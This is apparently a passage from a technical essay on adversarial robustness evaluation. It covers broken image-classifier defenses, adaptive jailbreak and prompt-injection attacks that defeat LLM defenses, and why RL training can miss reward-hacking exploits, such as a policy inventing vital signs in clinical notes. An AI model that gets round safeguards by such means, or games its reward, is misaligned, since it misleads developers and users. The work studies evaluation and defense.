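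*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a direct test of the attack. The test slightly modifies the defended network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack from the defense's original evaluation on it. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support any claim about the unmodified network. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 published defenses examined. The stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed.

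## The record of defenses that failed under stronger attacks

Researchers were breaking published defenses two years before the 2018 ICLR study and have continued since. Defensive distillation, a way of training classifiers, was an early target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, where it cut the success rate of their attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. The following summer, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a few changes to that attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and succeeded on 96.4% of images.

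Later papers tested many defenses at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten detectors of adversarial images and evaded all of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran the same automatic test on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve defenses for language models, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests.

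The table compares some of the early figures with the later ones. The image defenses are for CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise. Budgets differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defense | What the figure counts | First tests | Stronger attack | Stronger attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (MNIST) | Attacks that succeed | 0.45% | 96.4% | Carlini and Wagner |
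| Dropout detector (MNIST) | Attacks that succeed | 4% | 98% | Carlini and Wagner |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | Robust accuracy | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | Robust accuracy | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | Robust accuracy | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
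| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Standard adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |
| Meta SecAlign (language model) | Attacks that succeed | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |

### Losses that misled the search

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw class scores (logits) into probabilities. Distillation uses a version with a temperature $T$:

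$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The designer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives the possible labels for each training image, perhaps 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. A second network of the same shape is trained at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities, then runs at temperature 1 when it is used. Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes the network smoother and found that it could shrink the gradients an attacker relies on by a factor of $10^{30}$.

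Carlini and Wagner traced the small gradients to a rounding problem. During training, the network makes up for the division by 100 by producing logits about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, the logits are still that large but are no longer divided. If the top two logits differ by 5 after the division, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%. Without the division they differ by 500, and the runner-up's probability is around $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives the attack no information about which pixels to change.

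Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradient without changing the predicted class. With this change and two smaller ones, the attack needed to alter about 36 pixels per image on a distilled network. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

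In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Dividing the logits does not make that attack work, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could not explain why. But each of their three stronger attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, so the failure of the fast gradient sign method had not shown that none existed.

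Even an attacker who knows about a defense can choose a loss that doesn't work. The dropout detector runs a network many times with different neurons switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It caught 96% of the examples from two older attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector's uncertainty score into one function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. The uncertainty score varied over several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight balanced it against the size of the change to the image. They then drew several fixed versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would mislabel in the same way, which worked 98% of the time. If they had stopped after their first adaptive attack, the detector would have looked moderately strong.

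An attack's loss can also be easy to optimize but reward the wrong thing. In asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier picks a class, and a separate detector for that class decides whether to accept the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier now labels a picture of a cat "dog", only the dog detector matters, but the attack might use its remaining steps to raise the truck detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defense to hold because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

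Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that an optimizer could maximize it perfectly without producing a successful attack. The objective of ordinary reinforcement learning is also inconsistent when used to search for reward hacks, because a model can score well by giving good answers.

Croce and Hein designed a loss to avoid the scaling problem that had protected distillation. If $a$ is the logit of the correct class, $b$ is the highest logit of any other class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall, the loss is

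$$-\,\frac{a - b}{s_1 - s_3}$$

For a correctly classified image with logits 7, 4 and 1, the new loss is −(7 − 4)/(7 − 1), or −0.5. It is still −0.5 with logits 700, 400 and 100, so scaling up the logits doesn't help a defense against this loss. On one CIFAR-10 model whose paper had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, the attack left accuracy at 89.5% when it used the usual cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used a version of the new loss.

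### Searches that stopped too early

The ensemble diversity defense trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that no single change to an image will fool them all. Its paper reported 48.4% accuracy against many attacks, but three of these were close variants of one another and ran for only ten steps.

Tramèr and colleagues started from the same code. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and running 250 lowered it to 10%. More steps made no further difference, but this plateau was a limit of the search method, since repeating the attack from three random starting points lowered accuracy to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the edge of the misclassified region toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered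 it to 0%.

Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levels off after a few iterations because its step size is fixed, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Their version starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point so far. Their automatic test, AutoAttack, combines two forms of this attack with two other methods, including Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

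### Attacks built for a different model

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that a defense needs an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. They still broke all thirteen defenses they chose. The designers' own tests had often missed the weakness because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense.

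In a few cases the attack did not account for the defense. One of the thirteen defenses compresses each image before classifying it. Its designers attacked the classifier alone, then passed the resulting images through the compression step, and reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. That claim was implausible, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read some digits differently. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in their attack, which was easy because every step of the compression was differentiable. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed for an undefended network.

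Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen pictures and averages the classifier's predictions. Its designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the altered images, but averaging several failed attacks seldom produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every step of the attack. This lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense.

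The studies disagree about whether a standard test can prevent mistakes in evaluating defenses. Croce and Hein blame these mistakes on the need to tune attacks by hand, and note that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues got their evaluations wrong. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied.

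The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so small changes in the input can make the output jump. The paper that proposed it reported accuracies under attack of 50% and 52.4% for two adversarially trained versions. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5%, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image. AutoAttack was a much better test than the original evaluation but still greatly overstated robustness, which fits Croce and Hein's description of it as a minimum test.

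### Fixed test sets and language models

Language-model developers worry about jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful output from the model, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Nasr and colleagues found that designers mostly tested defenses on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose optimizers given little compute. They consider this testing worse than that done in image research a decade earlier.

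Some designers also trained their defenses on attacks like those in their tests. Such a defense may get a near-perfect score by blocking familiar wording. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

The twelve defenses belonged to four groups: added instructions in the prompt, further training on known attacks, separate filter models, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues chose among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human effort, using whichever they thought most likely to work against each defense. The automated attacks repeatedly propose an input, score the result and use the score to improve the next input. More than 500 people took part in a separate competition.

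Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. For two prompting defenses, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a standard fixed set of attacks and above 95% when attacks were found by search. One filter did better than the rest, but 71% of attacks still got through. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, because the classifiers that usually judge such outputs can also be fooled. They warn against using the figures to rank the defenses, since the tasks differed.

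The reinforcement-learning attack updates a language model with GRPO, an algorithm developers also use for ordinary training, and rewards the model for getting past a defense. It succeeded 98% of the time against one jailbreak defense and 100% against another. Reinforcement learning can therefore be effective at finding failures when it rewards the model for finding them.

The automated attacks also missed vulnerabilities. On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, evolutionary search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A team that relied on the search alone would have considered almost a third of these scenarios safe.

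Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have made adversarial machine learning problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure. Someone has to judge whether an attack on free text worked, as with reward models. Small changes in wording can also have large effects that gradients predict poorly. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for text than for images.

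### Designers who test their own defenses

A paper that proposes a defense is more impressive if the attacks in it fail. Its authors usually choose those attacks, write the code and decide when to stop. They have more reason to investigate an attack that works suspiciously well than one that fails.

The paper on one of the thirteen defenses, which used error-correcting codes, reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier with ten equally common classes could get more than about 10% right. The 40% figure was a sign that the attack was too weak, but the paper presented the accuracy curve as evidence that the defense's gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code, removed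 it, and brought accuracy with an ordinary limit on pixel changes from 57% to under 5%.

It is hard to tell how much of the record is due to incentives. Nearly all the errors make the defense look stronger than it is, but this would happen even if every author were indifferent to the outcome, because a weak attack can only overstate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a more innocent cause, which is that papers that broke defenses usually published only the final attack, so readers never learned how to find one. When they sent their results to the designers of the thirteen defenses, all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not respond.

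### How often defenses fail

Almost every defense in these studies failed, but the studies may overstate how often defenses fail in general. Attackers choose their targets and may prefer defenses that look weak, and failed attacks may never be published. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote most of the studies, so they are not independent samples of what attackers can do.

Some of the studies chose defenses in ways that limit selection bias. The ten detectors came from the first seven detection papers, and the ICLR study covered every accepted paper of a given type and found that seven of the nine defenses failed badly. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses before attacking them and reported every result. However, they took only one defense for each idea, and they chose k-winners-take-all partly because it masks gradients on purpose. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses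 to cover a range of techniques, so the failures are broad, but the sample isn't random.

Croce and Hein tested the widest sample, although it leaves out teams that didn't reply or couldn't supply a model. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of 49 deterministic models and 7 of 9 randomized ones, about a third of all the models. About half of the deterministic models lost less than 4 points. The failure rate is lower than in the other studies mainly because many of these models used some form of adversarial training.

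These results suggest that if a defense trains directly against strong attacks, its published accuracy is probably a few points too high, though some variants lose 20 or 30 points. If a defense relies on another mechanism and only its designers have tested it, it will more likely than not lose most of its claimed advantage. These estimates don't apply directly to reward models, which none of the studies sampled. But a low hacking rate from ordinary training is comparable to the figures in the "First tests" column, since nobody designed the search around the particular reward.

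### What held up

Adversarial training has the best record among defenses without a proof of robustness. The standard version lost 3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's $\ell_\infty$ results, which used extra training data, fell from 62.5% to 59.5%. These scores are from 2020 and do not describe the best models of 2026. Researchers have since kept a public leaderboard called RobustBench. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models by then and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack had achieved.

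Combining adversarial training with another defense often gave lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone. Adversarially trained k-winners-take-all fell to near zero. Another of the thirteen defenses, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 32%, while adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such losses to weak attacks during training, as Athalye and colleagues had for thermometer encoding.

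A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer on a given share of images. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the accuracy measured under attack. For one MNIST model, the proof guaranteed 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 points, a precision few robustness measurements reach. As of 2020, certified methods did not match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large budgets. A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was computed for, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes adaptive attacks that defeated certified defenses.

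## Why an ordinary training run can miss an exploit

An ordinary reinforcement learning run is a more restricted search than the attacks that broke these defenses. The KL penalty discourages the policy from making rare outputs common, and the policy learns only from outputs it has sampled. Either restriction can make the run miss an exploit, meaning a bad output or family of bad outputs that gets a higher reward than good ones.

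### What the KL penalty allows

To derive the optimum of the KL-penalized objective for a single prompt, define

$$\pi_\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi_\star(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms and leaves

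$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest at $\pi = \pi_\star$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this equivalence to describe training as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the prior. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the optimum as a ratio, in which $Z$ cancels:

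$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1)}{\pi_\star(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the exploits for a prompt have a combined base probability of one in a billion, and the reward model scores them 10 points above everything else. The optimal policy then multiplies their odds by $e^{10/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs that are exploits | KL from base policy (nats) |
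|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 0.002% | 0.0002 |
| 0.6 | 17 million | 1.7% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 490 million | 33% | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 72 billion | 98.6% | 20.4 |
| 0.25 | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | over 99.9999% | 20.7 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At $\beta = 1$, a team would have to read about 45,000 outputs to expect one hack, so it might well conclude that the reward was sound. Most of the increase in hacking happens as $\beta$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so a modest change to one training setting can turn a policy that rarely hacks into one that almost always does.

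Exploits make up half of the outputs when $\beta$ equals the score margin divided by the logarithm of the odds against an exploit, which is 10/20.7, or about 0.48. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use a threshold of the same form in a model with one good output and many rare, overrated bad ones. They also computed the exact optimum for a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and the only outputs allowed were the correct answer and the user's answer. The model started out wrong on 3.1% of the questions, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ was wrong on 37.7%.

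Ordinary runs often stay in the upper rows of the table. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that in well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the divergence grows at first and then rises only slowly, so the policy stays near the base policy.

### What sampling can find

The formula describes where training would end if it could weigh every possible output. A real run sees only its rollouts. If it draws ten million from the base policy in the example, the chance that even one is an exploit is

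$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^7} \approx 1\%$$

An even chance of seeing at least one hack would take about 690 million rollouts. So at $\beta = 0.25$, the run may well finish without a hack, even though the optimal policy hacks almost every time. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a language model gives every sequence some probability, but very unlikely sequences are practically impossible to reach with a limited number of samples.

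Finding one exploit may also not be enough for the policy to learn it. GRPO subtracts the mean score of the outputs sampled for the same prompt from each output's score, then divides by their standard deviation. If one output in a group of sixteen is an exploit and the other fifteen have equal scores, the exploit's normalized advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether it scored 10 points higher or 1,000. That difference in margin would be decisive in the formula for the optimum, but in the run each exploit leads to one update of ordinary size, and the policy may not sample another before training ends.

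The calculation assumes that the policy keeps sampling as the base policy would, but the policy changes as it learns, which can make an exploit much easier or harder to reach. An output might have a probability of one in a billion because it needs three unusual choices, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If only the full combination scores well, the run needs about a billion samples to find it. If each choice raises the score a little, the policy can learn them one at a time, and each takes only about a thousand samples to appear.

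Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues measured both effects in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Qwen3-8B didn't produce the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and it didn't afterwards either.

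These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so Clay and colleagues also changed the starting probability directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on the quotation until the model produced it 8% of the time, and training with the same reward then raised that rate to 92.5%. The length of the run also mattered, because even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps. Anyone who stopped at step 30 would have seen little sign that the reward favored the quotation.

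Partial credit changed the results. When the reward measured how close the text came to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem that another model solved 4% of the time, a reward for the final answer alone raised the rate to 10%, while a reward for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Clay and colleagues rewarded behavior they wanted, but the training algorithm would reinforce a hack in the same way. A low base probability therefore protects a reward much better when the exploit pays only once it is complete. A learned reward model gives every output a graded score, so it may supply such partial credit by accident, for example if each extra paragraph of padding earns a little more. The opposite can also happen, since a reward that hardly distinguishes the outputs a policy already writes makes training slow however accurate it is, as Razin, Wang and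 colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

The policy may also explore less widely later in training. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs and can exclude correct answers that the base model used to give. The same narrowing can presumably remove rare exploits before the policy samples them.

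Developers who check the reward on samples from the base policy have the same problem. In the one-in-a-billion example, if the exploits deserve the same score as everything else, the reward model's mean squared error on base outputs is only $10^{-9} \times 10^2$, or one in ten million. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a less extreme case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. Another language model scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented but plausible vital signs, such as blood pressure. Only 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented readings.

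Researchers labeled eight notes from the base model, used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions, and trained against the new judge. The share of notes with three or more invented readings rose to 19.8%, and a stronger model's rating of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they instead chose the eight notes from a distribution weighted toward outputs that training might favor, the share was 1.0% and the rating was 0.658. The number of labels was the same, so the improvement came from the choice of notes to label. However, the results average only three seeds, and the stronger model stood in for physicians.

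Researchers have also tried to estimate rare probabilities without waiting for the rare event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods on small models. Searching for inputs that cause the rare output, then correcting the estimate for the search, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than plain sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a line to the ten most extreme results in a test and extends it to much larger numbers of queries. This can work if rare failures are extreme versions of common ones, but the line would not predict an exploit of a different kind from anything in the sample.

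### Best-of-n as a narrower search

Best-of-$n$ sampling also depends on luck, and it can't build on what it finds because every draw comes from the unchanged base policy. It can select an output only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, so it can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most $n$. In the example, the best of 60,000 draws is an exploit at most 0.006% of the time, however much higher the exploit scores than other outputs.

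The formula for its KL divergence follows from ranking the outputs by score. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This assumes that the scores are continuous and that no output is likely to turn up twice. Gao and colleagues used the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$,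 where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely output. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied responses but can be far too high when the model often gives the same response.

A variant called soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $n$ grows, its output distribution approaches the KL-penalized optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the divergence from that optimum by $\log(1 + C^2/n)$, where $C$ is the standard deviation of $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its mean, both under the base policy. In the example at $\beta = 0.25$, $C^2$ is about a billion, so the bound is small only when $n$ is well into the billions.

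Best-of-$n$ can still do harm when exploits are common enough to sample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which raising $n$ against an imperfect reward must eventually make the outputs worse, and proposes a method for choosing a safer $n$.

### Overoptimization curves and later revisions

The gold score that Gao and colleagues saw rise and then fall followed a regular curve. Their reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

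$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The term with $a$ describes the early improvement, and the term with $b$ describes the damage from optimizing too far. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline came later.

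Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the first one using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it predicted the results correctly. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and they say it probably doesn't hold near there. It may therefore be a poor guide to short or tightly limited runs, which stay in that region.

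They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so equal KL doesn't mean an equally thorough search. When they added a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so in their setup the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on other settings. If the result holds more widely, a low hacking rate under a strong penalty means about as much as one from a short run.

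Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at nearly the same KL as the smaller one. But a comparison of two policies from one model family can't show how much more effectively a 2026 policy would search.

Later work has confirmed the general pattern. Direct alignment methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold judge. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

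Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they prove that the true improvement is at most

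$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The square root of $K$ matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The second term sets a ceiling that depends on the data. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the base policy can't raise this limit, though it can still raise the measured reward. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons raises the threshold on $K$ by only about 7 nats.

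Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 8,192. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly is stronger than the evidence that it follows the square root.

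These curves average over many outputs, so they show flaws that the policy finds often. In the one-in-a-billion example, even the largest best-of-$n$ experiment by Gao and colleagues would pick an exploit on only about 6 prompts in 100,000, which would hardly move the average. A gold score that is still rising shows that optimization has helped on balance so far, but the reward may still have serious flaws that the policy could find with more optimization.

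### When reward errors have heavy tails

By the ratio formula, an exploit with base probability $q$ becomes more likely than everything else combined once its score margin exceeds $\beta \log(1/q)$. With $\beta = 1$, a one-in-a-billion exploit needs a margin of 20.7, and one a billion times rarer needs 41.4. A KL penalty can therefore keep suppressing exploits as they get rarer only if their scores rise no faster than $\log(1/q)$.

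In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}\Pr(r > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t > 0$. In that case $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no optimum. They proved that for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

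For example, suppose the chance that a base output scores above $x$ is $1/x^2$. One output in a trillion then scores above a million. A policy that produces such outputs once in every 100,000 samples, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises its average reward by about 20 with a KL divergence from the base policy of less than 0.0002 nats. If the chance were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 17 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, hacks would account for almost the entire rise in reward, but the hacking rate would be only 0.001% and the typical output would be no better than before training.

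The outcome is better when the error in the reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if this error is also independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. For instance, a judge that overrates confident answers may make its largest errors on answers that are confidently wrong.

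They then looked at two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary responses looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the other model's scores for random text. The first model's scores for random text were ambiguous, and one plot of them showed heavier tails than a normal distribution. They also searched for text that one of the models would score highly. The best text they found scored only about 2 points above average. The base model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They conclude that these reward models are probably light-tailed.

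This is moderately reassuring about KL penalties, but samples of this size can't directly measure one-in-a-billion outputs, and the search used only one method for 1,000 iterations. Relying on a single attack was a similar mistake in the evaluations of image defenses. Light tails would only mean that a large enough $\beta$ can suppress the exploits. In the worked example, the exploits scored only 10 points above the other outputs, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ still hacked almost every time.

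Developers can avoid the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. They could also replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that increases more when very rare outputs become common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the measured reward bounded.

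### Matching attack settings to training settings

| Attack on a classifier | Reinforcement learning run | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget $\epsilon$ | KL limit, or the weight $\beta$ | $\epsilon$ limits the change to every input and keeps the right answer the same. KL is an average over outputs and doesn't keep their quality the same. |
| Attack steps | Training steps | An attack step improves one input. A training step changes the policy on all prompts, using only outputs it has sampled. |
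| Random restarts | Random seeds | Restarts begin at different points in the allowed set. Seeds usually share one base policy. |
| Samples per gradient estimate | Rollouts per prompt | Extra samples make the attack's direction more accurate. Extra rollouts also decide which outputs the run sees at all. |
| Loss on the correct label | Reward | A high loss means that the classifier is failing. A high reward may mean that the answer is good. |

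A tight KL limit doesn't rule out rare exploits the way a small $\epsilon$ rules out large changes to an image, because a policy can use its whole KL allowance on a few outputs. With a limit of 1 nat, a policy could still raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion exploit to about 6%. Short runs usually miss such exploits because the policy never samples them.

More training steps can make a run a stronger attack in one respect, because a trick the policy learns on one prompt may carry over to thousands of others, whereas PGD starts over on each image. But extra steps don't change what the run is searching for. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, it exposed reward model errors on 7.6% of test prompts, while a search aimed at such errors exposed them on every prompt.

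Running more seeds helps less than adding restarts does. Ten runs of ten million rollouts would raise the chance of sampling the exploit from about 1% to about 10%, if every run sampled like the base policy. Changing the base policy could help more, because an output that one model produces once in a billion attempts may be fairly common in another.

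## When the reward gives the search nothing to follow

A classifier that rounds its input gives PGD a gradient of zero, so the attack never changes the original image. A reward model can stall reinforcement learning in a similar way. If it gives almost the same score to everything a policy currently writes, training barely changes the policy, even if some worthless output that the policy almost never writes would score far higher. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this, because even the exact gradient is tiny.

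### Reward variance and the policy gradient

For a single prompt, let $V$ be the average reward of the policy's outputs. Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

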